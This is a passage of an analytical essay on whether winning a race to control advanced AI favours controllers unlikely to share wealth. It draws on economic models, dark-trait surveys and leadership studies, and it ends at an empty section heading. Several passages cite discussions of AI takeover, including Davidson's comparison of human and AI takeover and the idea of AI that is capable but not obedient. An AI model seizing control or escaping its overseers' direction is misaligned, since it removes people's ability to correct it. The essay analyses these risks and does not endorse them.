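# Whether winning a race for control of advanced AI selects for controllers unlikely to share

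## The case for cheap sharing and the objection about who wins

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, and much of the work of soldiers and police. Whoever directs such systems could then hold a large share of the world's wealth and most of its armed force. Some writers on AI expect ordinary people to live very well, because AI would make its owners so rich that providing for all of humanity would cost them almost nothing. Others think that a person who wins a struggle for that much power may not want to give even a little.

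The *controller* is the person or small group whose instructions the most powerful AI systems end up obeying. It could be a president, a company's chief executive, or a handful of officials and engineers who agree among themselves. The dispute assumes that the systems obey somebody. If nobody manages to make them obedient, the main worries are different, and the character of the people at the top matters much less.

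### Why a few people might stop needing the rest

Power today is unequal, but many people hold some of it. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet over two billion live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. Rulers and tycoons still need a great many people to carry out what they want done.

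*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, December 2024) explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, could remove the reasons states have to treat their people well. The essay uses the term *labour-replacing AI* for systems that do most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that employers would pay little for human work. Most people would lose their wages and their leverage. Since the industrial revolution, states that wanted to be strong have needed skilled workers, customers with money to spend and talent from every class, so competition between states has pushed them to provide schooling and a fair amount of freedom. Workers could also strike, and part of the army could threaten a coup. Once AI runs both the economy and the army, a government can ignore its population without losing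 anything. L Rudolf L compares this with feudalism, under which a lord took as much as he could from his peasants but needed them alive, whereas a lord with labour-replacing AI would not need them at all.

About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms. When machines took over the farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to be different. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argues that AI is coming to match the whole range of human cognitive abilities, so it would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. His main fear about fully autonomous weapons is that one person or a handful could run an army of drones without anybody else's cooperation. Soldiers have brought down governments by refusing to fire on crowds, and a drone army would remove that check.

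Courts, elections and a free press might still restrain a controller. But the forum post *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* points out that these restraints depend on one another, so eroding one makes the next easier to erode. A court ruling is also less effective when one party holds nearly all the money and weapons.

Some people think this is too gloomy. A commenter under that post cited Norway, which grew rich on oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian, but conceded that Norway is a single case and that oil makes up far less than 95% of its economy. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), a reply to L Rudolf L, the blogger Scott Alexander finds it "pretty likely" that governments will step in while they still can, and that voters will tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats more willingly than they tax the rich now. If he is right, the public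 keeps its political influence and doesn't have to rely on anyone's kindness, so the argument about kindness concerns the futures in which he is wrong.

### The cheap-sharing argument

People who expect generous controllers can grant everything above about lost leverage. Their case, the *cheap-sharing argument*, holds that AI will make its controllers so rich that even slight goodwill would lead them to provide well for everyone. A bare version comes from another commenter under the same post, who had heard it from others and was unsure how far to believe it. With the cost set out as a step of its own, it runs like this:

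1. AI will bring wealth on a scale nobody has seen.
2. "More than zero people are more than zero altruistic."
3. At least some of those people will end up with a considerable part of the wealth and power.
4. Keeping everybody else alive and comfortable would cost them a tiny part of what they have, perhaps a millionth.
5. So they will pay it, rather than watch an enormous catastrophe that they could have prevented for almost nothing.

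The argument is attractive because it requires only a little generosity from anyone. As the commenter noted, to reject the conclusion one has to suppose a very large amount of callousness or indifference, or some other force strong enough to cancel the wish to help.

Alexander made the same point more cheerfully in January 2026. His essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that AI will soon fix everyone's place in society for good and leave them in a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks most futures end in either annihilation or plenty for all, with a narrow range of futures in between where oligarchs capture everything. He tells his readers they will be fine even then. Their "worst-case scenario is owning a terraformed moon in one of [Amodei's] galaxies", because Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

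In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculates how little wealth would have to be shared to keep people as well off, in absolute terms, as they are now. If the economy grows 100-fold, which he takes to be the scale of the industrial revolution, sharing 1% of the resulting wealth would be enough, because that 1% would equal all the wealth there is today. If it grows a million-fold, his figure for settling the solar system, the share falls to 0.0001%. In general, if the economy grows by a factor of G, the share needed is 1/G. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the world to reach the target. He still considers coups by AI company executives and rule by a tiny number of people "serious concerns", though more for the sake of democracy and freedom than because he expects his readers to be poor.

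L Rudolf L considers a less generous case, in which the rest of the world depends on American billionaires who spend only 1% of their wealth on foreigners. Their fortunes would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. The figures are consistent, since giving eight billion people $500,000 each takes $4 quadrillion, which is 1% of $400 quadrillion, and halving that total 16 times gives starting fortunes of about $6 trillion. L Rudolf L notes that an economy that doubled every few months would complete 16 doublings quickly.

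These sums can go wrong in two ways. First, growth does not multiply everything. Alexander expects land on Earth to soar in price, so a share that buys a moon might not buy a house in its owner's home town. Second, his sums show savers prospering without charity, since $25,000 in the stock market today would become $2.5 million after 100-fold growth, but this works only if the controller respects other people's shares. Simon Lermen, in *On owning galaxies* (January 2026), thinks it is unimaginative to suppose that property rights would survive such an upheaval and turn AI stocks into galaxies. If Lermen is right, savers depend as much as everybody else on what the controller chooses to give.

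A controller who would lose little by sharing may still not want to share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, made this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He was writing about AIs that nobody controls, but the same arithmetic applies to people. Earth catches about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to strangers who ask for it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because one stranger's letter is not a catastrophe, and giving $77 to each of eight billion people would cost more than $600 billion, several times what he has. It still shows the gap between steps 4 and 5, since having little to lose removes a reason to refuse but does not create a wish to give.

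### The objection

The argument runs into trouble at step 3. Step 2 is about people in general, and hardly anyone would deny it. If a lottery decided who controlled AI, the winner would very probably have at least a little goodwill. But the controller will be someone who sought control of the most powerful technology in the world and beat everyone else who wanted it, and the qualities that help a person do that may conflict with kindness. In Alexander's moon example, the reassurance rests on one man having signed a giving pledge, and a rival who had signed nothing might win instead.

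The number of winners also matters. With a thousand controllers, a few generous ones might be enough, provided that the others let them help. But someone in the forum thread asked why the poor should all end up under the protection of the generous few and not under someone less altruistic. If there is only one controller, the cheap-sharing argument works only if that person happens to care about others.

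Tom Davidson argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that people willing to seize power over the world are more likely than others to be self-obsessed, manipulative or cruel. The forum writer cousin_it argued in 2026 that rule by one or a few people with obedient AI would probably turn out terribly, and that if several such rulers competed, those who cared least about ordinary people would tend to win.

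Their main opponent is Seth Herd, who debated cousin_it and then made his case in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means AI far more capable than any human. Herd accepts that powerful people have somewhat worse temperaments than average, but he believes most of them have more goodwill than malice and that a ruler with nothing left to fear would improve with time.

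### Two claims inside "power corrupts"

The saying that power corrupts combines two claims that can be true or false independently. The first is that people who win power already differed from others in ways that helped them enter or win the contest, which is a *selection effect*. The second is that having power changes people, whatever they were like before, which is an *effect of holding power*.

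Imagine a town of a hundred people with a council of ten. A researcher gives every resident $10 and asks how much they would like to pass on to a stranger. Councillors pass on $1 each and everyone else passes on $3. Power may have made the councillors less generous, if all one hundred residents used to give $3 and the ten dropped to $1 after a few months in office. Or the ten may always have given $1, and the same hard-headedness that makes them give less also got them elected. The researcher's figures would be identical either way. To find out which explanation is right, somebody would have to test the councillors before they ran for office, or assign the seats by lot and see whether the winners started giving less.

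The remedies differ too. If the ten were always stingy, choosing councillors by lot would bring in people who give $3. If office made them stingy, a lottery wouldn't help, and the town would do better with short terms and close supervision. Both explanations can be true, each accounting for part of the $2.

Davidson worries mainly that the race selects for people unlikely to share. In the forum thread, cousin_it also stressed that power corrupts most people, especially when they hold it over a group they see as alien. Another participant disagreed, arguing that power doesn't change a ruler's values but distorts his view of the world, because his subordinates have every reason to flatter him. An honest AI adviser might correct that. Herd goes further and thinks that completely secure power would make a decent person better, but doesn't count on it to redeem a truly horrible one.

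### How researchers measure character and generosity

Much of the evidence comes from psychology and experimental economics. Psychologists use the term *dark traits* for four tendencies: Machiavellianism, a cold readiness to manipulate other people; narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and of what one deserves; psychopathy, a combination of callousness, recklessness and lack of remorse; and sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain. The first three make up the *dark triad*. Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires. Everyone falls somewhere on the scale, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

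The town researcher ran a *dictator game*, in which one person alone decides how to divide a sum of money with others. Since the recipients cannot refuse or retaliate, economists take whatever the "dictator" gives as a rough sign of goodwill. The dictator's position resembles that of a controller who depends on nobody. But a dollar given away in the game is a tenth of the giver's money, whereas the cheap-sharing argument concerns gifts the giver would barely notice, so someone who keeps all $10 might still give away a millionth of a galaxy.

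The *standard deviation* (SD) is the usual unit for measuring how far people are from the average on a trait. Men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so a man two SDs above average is 14 centimetres taller than average, and only about one man in 44 is taller than he is. A *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two measures move together. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If a dark trait and high rank correlated at 0.2, people two SDs above average on rank would be, on average, 0.4 SDs above the mean on the trait. That is a real difference, but plenty of kind people would still hold high rank. A correlation of any size also doesn't show whether the trait or the rank came first.

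### What the argument turns on

Whether the winner shares depends a good deal on how much goodwill sharing requires. If a little is enough, selection would have to be very strong to produce a controller who gives nothing. But a little may not be enough if the controller has other uses for the wealth or dislikes some of the people who would receive it. The outcome also depends on whether people who seek and gain power differ from everyone else, and by how much. Ordinary careers may be a poor guide to that, because a race to build AI could reward different qualities from an election or a civil war. It could favour technical skill and the trust of colleagues, or a willingness to drop promises that slow a company down.

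The winner will hold power for years, perhaps centuries, and may become kinder or harsher over that time. Nobody has ever held power this complete, so the evidence has to come from laboratory studies, rulers who could still lose power, and the giving habits of the very rich. The controller may also be a group, which can treat outsiders worse or better than any of its members would alone.

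## How much goodwill cheap sharing needs, and how far selection could remove it

The cheap-sharing argument depends on the controller having some goodwill, and the objection is that the contest may select against such people. Simple algebra shows how little goodwill could be enough, and statistics show how strongly a contest would have to select to remove it.

### A controller who can afford anything

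Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a controller has an income of W dollars a year, gives S of it to everyone else and spends the rest on their own aims. The controller's *goodwill weight*, A, is how much they value everyone else's welfare relative to those aims. It can be positive, zero or negative. Suppose also that money counts logarithmically, so that doubling an income is worth the same whether it starts at a million dollars or a billion. The controller then picks the S that makes this sum as large as possible:

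ln(W − S) + A ln(S)

The first term is the value of the money kept, and the second is the value, to the controller, of what other people get. One more dollar kept adds 1/(W − S), and one more dollar given adds A/S. The controller stops giving when the two are equal, which happens at S = A(W − S), or

S/W = A/(1 + A)

The fraction given away depends only on A, so a controller who grows a thousand times richer gives a thousand times more.

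If A = 0.01, a 1% rise in what everyone else receives matters to the controller a hundredth as much as a 1% rise in the controller's own spending. World output is about $120 trillion a year. If AI multiplied it by 1,000 and the controller owned all of it, W would be $120 quadrillion. The controller would give away 0.99% of that, or roughly $150,000 a year for each of 8 billion people, which is ten times today's average output per person. If A were only 0.001, each person would still receive about $15,000 a year, which equals today's average.

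The model also explains how people with the same character could produce misery in one century and plenty in another. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd discusses the nobles of imperial Russia late in the period of serfdom, who squeezed their serfs mostly out of greed and, he thinks, seldom out of sadism. He takes this to mean that they put a small positive weight on other people's welfare. One per cent of a poor estate's harvest would not have fed its serfs, but 1% of $120 quadrillion would make their descendants rich. Herd admits that he knows the period entirely from asking two AI models about it, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

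### Where the model breaks

If A is zero, the second term vanishes and the controller gives nothing, however large W becomes. Herd answers that A is rarely exactly zero, because the average person gives strangers little but seldom nothing. The logarithm makes this answer look stronger than it is, because it makes the first dollar given infinitely valuable, so any A above zero produces a gift. A real person can feel faintly sorry for strangers all their life and never send them anything, but the model can't represent such a person.

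If A is negative, the controller wants other people to be worse off, and a rich controller can afford to harm them as easily as to help them. The same calculation with the sign reversed implies that a controller with a weight of -0.01 would spend about 1% of their income on doing harm. On an income of $120 quadrillion, that would be $1.2 quadrillion, enough to do a great deal of harm.

A third failure needs no ill will. Suppose the controller has a project that can absorb any amount of money, such as settling as many galaxies as possible, and cares about the last galaxy as much as the first. Every dollar kept is then worth the same amount, k, and the controller maximises

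k(W − S) + A ln(S)

A dollar given still adds A/S, so giving stops at S = A/k, which doesn't depend on W. If this controller gives away 1% of their income when it equals today's world output, that is $150 per person per year. With a thousand times the income, they still give $150 per person.

Commenters on Tom Davidson's Forethought essay disagreed about what very rich people go on wanting. One argued that people's needs are never fully met. Calling air conditioning a necessity would have been laughable two hundred years ago, the commenter said, and people in wealthy countries still pursue far more than they need while sharing little with strangers. But the commenter assumed logarithmic utility, under which a controller who always wants more still gives away the same 1%. The amount shared stops growing with wealth only if each extra unit of wealth is worth as much to the controller as the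 last.

Another commenter replied that people who have enough to eat mostly want things from other people, such as love or admiration, so a ruler would want people around. The first commenter was not reassured, because some rulers want other people's fear, and AI companions might be funnier and more attractive than human ones.

Herd asks how many galaxies one person can enjoy alone. There is probably a limit, but a plan to spread a religion across the stars might use resources without limit. He grants that a ruler could value other projects so highly that nothing went to people's wellbeing.

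Average kindness therefore matters much less than how many people have an A of zero or below, and how many have unlimited ambitions. Doubling A from 0.01 to 0.02 would raise everyone's income from about $150,000 to almost $300,000, but lowering it from 0.001 to zero would leave them with nothing. Psychologists have collected a good deal of data on the first group and almost none on the second.

### How common ill will is

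The questionnaire for the "Dark Factor" measures something close to A. In *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences*, Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler (2024) use it to measure aversive personality, which they describe as a tendency to give one's own utility more weight than other people's. They take the Dark Factor to be the common core of all dark traits. Nearly everyone puts themselves first to some degree, and a controller with A = 0.01 does so to an enormous degree. The worrying people are those at the far end, who disregard others entirely or enjoy hurting them.

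*What is malevolence?*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about how to do the most good), reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Of these, 16.7% agreed or strongly agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two. Almost 12% said that hurting people would not make them very uncomfortable.

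The first figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because the statement refers only to "some people". A respondent may have been thinking of a violent father or a war criminal while wishing the rest of humanity well. A single value of A cannot describe someone who gives most people a positive weight and a few a negative one. Even so, a controller who hated just 1% of humanity would have 80 million potential victims.

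More than two million people have also taken the Dark Factor test on the researchers' website, DarkFactor.org. About 3% of them average at least 4 out of 5. Someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one would score 4.

But online surveys of volunteers are bad at measuring rare attitudes. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 American volunteers questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a type of icebreaker of which only two were ever built. Altogether, 18% failed at least one of four such questions. Pew Research Center, where Mercer works, says respondents like these can make a survey overstate support for political violence.

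As a rough correction, suppose that 18% of the 37,000 respondents clicked at random. Two of the five possible answers count as agreement, so 40% of the random clickers would have said they wanted to make people suffer, which accounts for about 7 of the 17 percentage points. Among sincere respondents, the rate would be about 12%. The rate of indifference to hurting people would fall from 12% to about 6%.

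That correction may be too large for DarkFactor.org, whose visitors come for a personality score and have less reason to rush than people who answer surveys for rewards. But they also chose to take a test of how dark they are, and nobody knows which way that skews the result. There is also an error in the opposite direction. *What is malevolence?* argues that people usually understate their dark traits, partly to look good and partly because they deceive themselves, and that those who would game a questionnaire when something was at stake are probably more worrying than those who would not.

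Surveys weighted to match national populations give a partial check. In *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues asked 12,250 people in four countries whether they agreed with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground", then statistically grouped respondents with similar answers. The group that favoured destruction for its own sake made up 3% of the British sample, 5% of the American, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. One polling company ran the British and American surveys and another ran the other two, so the gap may reflect who answers each company's surveys more than differences between the countries. Weighting doesn't remove careless respondents either, and anyone who agreed with every statement would have been placed in this group.

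Clinical research gives lower numbers, though they depend heavily on the definition. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people. The rate of psychopathy was 1.9% in ordinary community samples, which is probably where the common figure of about 2% comes from. It was 1.2% when measured with the standard clinical checklist, which relies on interviews and gives weight to criminal behaviour. The pooled rate for all samples was 4.5%, but seven of the 16 consisted of university students, who scored higher. The rate among employees of certain organisations was 12.9%, based on only three studies and 668 people. Rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21%.

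The rate of narcissistic personality disorder also depends on how it is defined. In a survey of 43,093 American adults, the rate was 6.2% if at least one symptom had to cause trouble in the person's life, and 1.0% if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to. Even the looser rule may be too strict here, because a narcissist whose symptoms cause no trouble is better placed to gain power.

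None of these figures is the share of people whose goodwill weight is zero or below. A callous person can still give to charity out of vanity, for example. A reasonable guess from this evidence is between 2% and 10%, and the width of that range matters as much as the strength of selection.

### What selection does to the odds

Suppose that success in the contest for control is normally distributed, and that the winner comes from the top 1 in 1,000 people. People in that group average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean for success. If the correlation between success and a dark trait is r, their expected score on the trait is 3.37 × r standard deviations above average.

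About 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the mean on any normally distributed trait. The table gives the share of winners who would pass that threshold, and the share who would pass a lower one that 10% of people reach. The three correlations are examples. A correlation of 0.05 between a personality trait and worldly success is very weak, and 0.30 is fairly strong.

| Correlation r | Average shift among winners | Winners past the mark that 2.3% of people reach | Winners past the mark that 10% of people reach |
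|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 SD | 3% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 0.51 SD | 7% | 22% |
| 0.30 | 1.01 SD | 15% | 39% |

(Sliding the whole bell curve to the right would give 16% where the table has 15%. The true figure is slightly lower because winners also vary a little less than everyone else.)

On these numbers, a contest of this kind would not reliably select very callous or cruel people. With a correlation of 0.15, about 30% of winners would be less dark than the average person. Even at 0.30, 85% would fall short of the two-SD mark. But the remaining 15% chance of a very callous or cruel person in permanent charge of everything is a terrible risk, and it is higher than Herd's estimate of 1% to 10% for a truly horrible outcome. The right-hand columns show why the poor surveys are a problem. At r = 0.05, widening the dangerous group from 2.3% to 10% of the population adds more risk than tripling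 the correlation.

The arithmetic assumes normal distributions, a linear relation and a single round of selection, and each assumption could fail.

Control of AI would probably take several rounds to win. Someone might first have to rise to the top of a company, then lead it past its rivals, and then outmanoeuvre a government. If each round picks 1 in 1,000 and luck is independent between rounds, the shifts nearly add up. Two rounds at r = 0.15 shift the winners about as much as one round at 0.30, and three rounds at 0.15 would put roughly 30% of winners past the two-SD mark. Three such rounds select one person in a billion, which is not absurd for the most powerful position in history. But a round that depends on colleagues' trust might favour kinder people and partly offset the others.

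The relation may also be curved. *What is malevolence?* notes that the reckless side of psychopathy is associated with prison and homelessness. If a moderate level of a dark trait helps people win but a high level ruins them, the table overstates how many winners have extreme levels. In some places, though, selection may be far stronger than the table assumes. The same review suggests that rising to the top in a country like North Korea may favour malevolence so heavily that its frequency in the population hardly matters. With a correlation of 0.6, half of all winners would be past the two-SD mark.

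Fat tails could change the result in either direction, depending on which ingredient of success has them. A trait has fat tails if extreme cases are more common than in a bell curve. If only ruthlessness has them, the most successful people will mostly be extraordinarily ruthless, because the other ingredients don't vary enough to explain such success. If luck or technical talent has them instead, the most successful people will mostly be extraordinarily lucky or gifted, and close to average in character.

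### The kind of person who would seize power

In a Forethought essay comparing a takeover by humans with a takeover by AI, Davidson argues that we should compare the average human who would actually seize power with the average AI that would, rather than the average human with the average AI. The fact that someone has taken over the world is evidence about their character. People vary enormously in how moral they are, so the selection effect he fears "could be very strong".

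He thinks whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on what they want for the long run. This replaces his first suggestion, that only people whose values are bad enough would take over. "All consequentialists want to take over", he writes, meaning that anyone who judges actions purely by their results would like the power to bring about good ones. A coup is therefore strong evidence that its leader doesn't feel bound by rules, but weaker evidence that the leader wishes people harm.

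Davidson draws that conclusion mainly for AI, whose developers might succeed in giving it good values but fail to make it obedient. The conclusion is less reassuring for humans, in whom bad values and disobedience tend to go together. Dark traits correlate with one another, which is why psychologists speak of a Dark Factor, so somebody who breaks every rule on the way to power is more likely than average to be callous. Still, the correlation is far from perfect. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before it offered any obvious prospect of power, and *What is malevolence?* takes this as a sign that he sincerely believed in it. His example shows that a usurper can have real ideals and that those ideals may do little to protect anyone.

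Davidson also argues that people with dark traits often treat others badly to get something, and that a world leader surrounded by abundance has less to gain from doing so. In the model, someone who lied and cheated to reach power may still have a small positive A, which is enough for them to share. A commenter on the Forethought essay observed that practical reasons for kindness would disappear too. Most conquerors had such reasons to get along with other people, but a controller with obedient AI would not, so their behavior would depend on what they had wanted all along.

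Davidson's correction also bears on the third failure of the model, the project that can use any amount of money. If two equally rich people are offered a gamble that either multiplies their fortune by 1,000 or divides it by 1,000, the one who values money logarithmically will accept only if the chance of winning is above 50%. The one who values every dollar equally will accept a chance of about 1 in 1,000. People with limitless plans would therefore enter a dangerous contest for control of AI at odds that would deter almost everyone else, even if they were no crueller than average. In the model, they are also the people whose gifts stop growing as they get richer.

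## Who seeks power and who is chosen to lead

To end up in charge, a person has to seek the position, and then other people have to promote them, vote for them or lose to them. Callous people could have an advantage at either stage.

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known argument that the worst people tend to win power, in a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) called "Why the Worst Get on Top". He thought a state as powerful as the Nazi one would attract thugs whoever founded it. Many people at the time believed instead that Nazi rule was brutal because thugs happened to have seized the state, and that decent people could run an equally powerful state decently. Hayek argued that anyone who wants absolute power needs a large and united following, and he expected the best people to be scarce in it. He thought that educated people disagree too much to unite, that gullible people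 will accept a creed if they hear it loudly and often enough, and that a crowd agrees more easily on an enemy than on anything constructive.

Such a regime also needs people to spy, deceive and intimidate. Anyone with scruples will turn those jobs down, so being willing to do them helps people get promoted. Hayek quoted the economist Frank Knight, who thought the rulers of such a state were about as likely to dislike power as a tender-hearted person was to become the whipping-master on a slave plantation.

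Part of this may not apply to AI, because a controller with obedient machines needs neither a mass following nor human torturers. But Hayek's broader idea, that the nature of a job determines who wants it, applies to any position of power. Economists have tested it on people choosing careers.

### Who wants to work for the state

Hanna and Wang (2017) found in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* that cheats in India are more likely than honest people to want a government job. They asked 669 final-year university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. Students earned half a rupee for each point they reported. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but honest totals average 147 points and reach 173 only about 1% of the time, and 34% of the students reported totals that high.

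Students whose dice totals were above the median were 6.3 percentage points more likely to prefer a government job. The students also played a dictator game, in which they divided 50 rupees between themselves and a charity. Those who kept more for themselves were also more likely to want a government job. This result bears more directly on sharing than the dice result does, because it concerns generosity and not just honesty.

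To test whether the dice game predicted behaviour at work, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses, who played for sweets. Inspectors had been making surprise visits to the nurses' clinics for two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent on a day for which they collected pay.

In Denmark, which regularly ranks as the least corrupt country in the world, the pattern is reversed. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found that the students who wanted to work for the state tended to be the more honest ones. They tested 862 Copenhagen students of law, economics and political science, the fields that produce most of Denmark's senior officials. In each of 40 rounds, a student thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported which number they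 had thought of, winning money if it matched the roll.

An honest student will match one roll in six. If a student lies a fraction θ of the time, the chance of reporting a match rises to 1/6 + (5/6)θ. Barfort and colleagues turned this around to estimate how often each student had lied:

θ = (6/5) × (matches/40 − 1/6)

A student who reported 20 matches, for example, probably lied about 40% of the time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two choices out of eight kinds of job lied 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Students who gave more in a dictator game were more honest and more interested in public service.

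Smaller studies have had mixed results. Barfort and colleagues cite an experiment at two Indian universities that found more dishonesty at the one that prepares students for government careers, and an Indonesian study that found no link between taking bribes in a game and wanting a public-sector job. In Germany, Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) had police applicants play a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to give back. Applicants gave back more than people who had not applied.

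Hanna and Wang's account of how people choose jobs can explain why India and Denmark differ. In their model, a student applies to the government if

k + g(P, C) > f(A)

The government salary is k, and f(A) is what a private employer would pay someone of ability A. The term g(P, C) is whatever else a person gets from the government job. People who like serving the public (P) get satisfaction, and people inclined to cheat (C) get bribes or pay for days they skip work.

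In India, cheats can make a good deal of extra income in a government job. Danish officials can too, and courts have convicted more than ten public employees of taking bribes from a single IT company, but such cases are rare. Danish ministries also pay starting salaries that are typically 5,000 kroner (about $830) a month lower than those at banks and law firms. The dishonest students cared more about money, so they preferred the private sector. When Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between hypothetical jobs at nine different pay gaps, higher government salaries attracted more of the dishonest ones.

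Two countries are too few to prove this explanation, and the games and the students' fields of study differed as well, but the Danish pay questions support it. The Danish state gets honest recruits partly because its jobs don't appeal to people who want to be rich. A contest for control of AI would appeal to them, because control of the most powerful systems would offer a greedy person more than any other position in the world, with no pay cut to put them off. That control would also offer more than any other position to someone who wanted to end poverty.

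Most officials never hold much power, so politicians are a closer comparison. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, 2017) matched Swedish politicians to population registers and to the tests that young men took for military service. The politicians had scored above average on intelligence and on a psychologist's rating of leadership capacity, and they were more capable than their own siblings. They also came from rich and poor families in roughly the same proportions as other Swedes. A reader of Hayek's chapter would not expect these results, but Hayek was writing about dictatorships, and Sweden is a rich democracy.

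But neither of the Swedish tests measured honesty or generosity, which able politicians may lack. In India and Denmark, the more able students cheated about as much as the others. If those results hold elsewhere, a contest that rewards ability will produce capable winners whose honesty is about average.

### Narcissists and first impressions

Once people have entered a profession, someone decides who is promoted to lead. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of many studies of narcissism in ordinary people, not psychiatric patients. Most of the studies of who becomes a leader used the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire in which people choose one statement from each pair, such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". Another questionnaire, designed for employers, includes the statement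 "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again."

Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism and becoming a leader correlated at 0.12, or 0.16 after correcting for imprecise measurement. But "becoming a leader" usually meant only that observers or group members said a person had seemed most like the leader in a discussion group with no appointed one. Twelve of the samples consisted of undergraduates.

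The narcissists' advantage may also fade. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known the person longer, though the gap could be due to chance. Grijalva and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, in which the same groups met repeatedly over several weeks. People found the narcissists confident and entertaining after the first meeting but hostile and arrogant by the end. Colleagues, investors and rivals watch the head of an AI company for years, so 0.09 may be the better estimate for that role.

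Narcissists seem to be chosen as leaders mostly because they are extraverted, meaning sociable, energetic and assertive. Extraversion correlates at 0.55 with narcissism and at 0.33 with becoming a leader. If extraversion alone explained the link between narcissism and leadership, the two should correlate at about 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.18, slightly more than the 0.16 in the data. When Grijalva and colleagues compared equally extraverted people, the more narcissistic ones were no more likely to become leaders.

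This doesn't make the winners any less narcissistic, since people who rise because they are outgoing still tend to have a higher opinion of themselves than the average person does. But narcissism has several components, and the data suggest that groups choose leaders for being outgoing and are indifferent to the other components. If narcissists share less because they feel entitled to more than other people, and not because they are outgoing, then the selection is mostly for a component that doesn't reduce sharing.

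Across 32 samples of people at work, narcissists were no better or worse at leading than anyone else. The correlation between narcissism and effectiveness was 0.03, but it rose to 0.29 when narcissists rated their own leadership.

A correlation of 0.16 is close to the middle row of the table in the arithmetic of selection, where about 7% of 1-in-1,000 winners exceeded a threshold that 2.3% of people exceed. The same correlation would be hard to notice among ordinary managers. If managers are the top fifth of the workforce by career success, they would average only about 0.3 SDs more narcissistic than everyone else. Someone who had worked for a dozen pleasant bosses could wrongly conclude that people at the very top are no more narcissistic than average.

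### Psychopathy without the coldness

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders. They were slightly worse at leading, and clearly worse at the kind of leadership that inspires people. The three researchers looked for the evidence after seeing newspaper claims that one chief executive in five is a psychopath, according to Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018).

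Psychopathic tendencies gave men a small advantage in becoming leaders and women almost none, and only women with these tendencies received worse ratings for effectiveness. The result for men is the relevant one here because most heads of state and AI companies are men. In a summary for SPSP, a professional society of personality and social psychologists, Landay and Harms concluded that organisations are failing altogether to screen out men with these traits.

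Researchers who study psychopathy in the workplace describe it as a combination of boldness, impulsiveness and meanness, where meanness is a lack of empathy. The lack of empathy is the main concern for the cheap-sharing argument, whereas a bold controller might share as readily as a timid one.

*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a survey of 3,387 people, measured these traits separately. The number of leadership positions a person had held correlated at 0.13 with their total psychopathy score, 0.15 with fearless dominance (which is close to boldness), 0.09 with self-centred impulsivity, and only 0.05 with coldheartedness. With a correlation that weak, the contest would barely favour coldhearted people.

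That may be the most encouraging number in this literature, but the true figure is probably somewhat above 0.05, because short questionnaires measure each ingredient imprecisely, which pushes correlations towards zero. On the other hand, people with psychopathic traits may exaggerate how many positions they have held, which would inflate the correlation. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad, Big Five, and Leadership Intention* cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy was associated with having held more leadership positions, but not with being regarded as a leader by peers.

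Machiavellianism may even reduce a person's chances of becoming a leader. The leaders in *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* were less Machiavellian and more agreeable than the other participants. Once the researchers allowed for the overlap between traits, only extraversion, openness to experience and dominance still predicted who became a leader.

### Disagreeable students, fourteen years later

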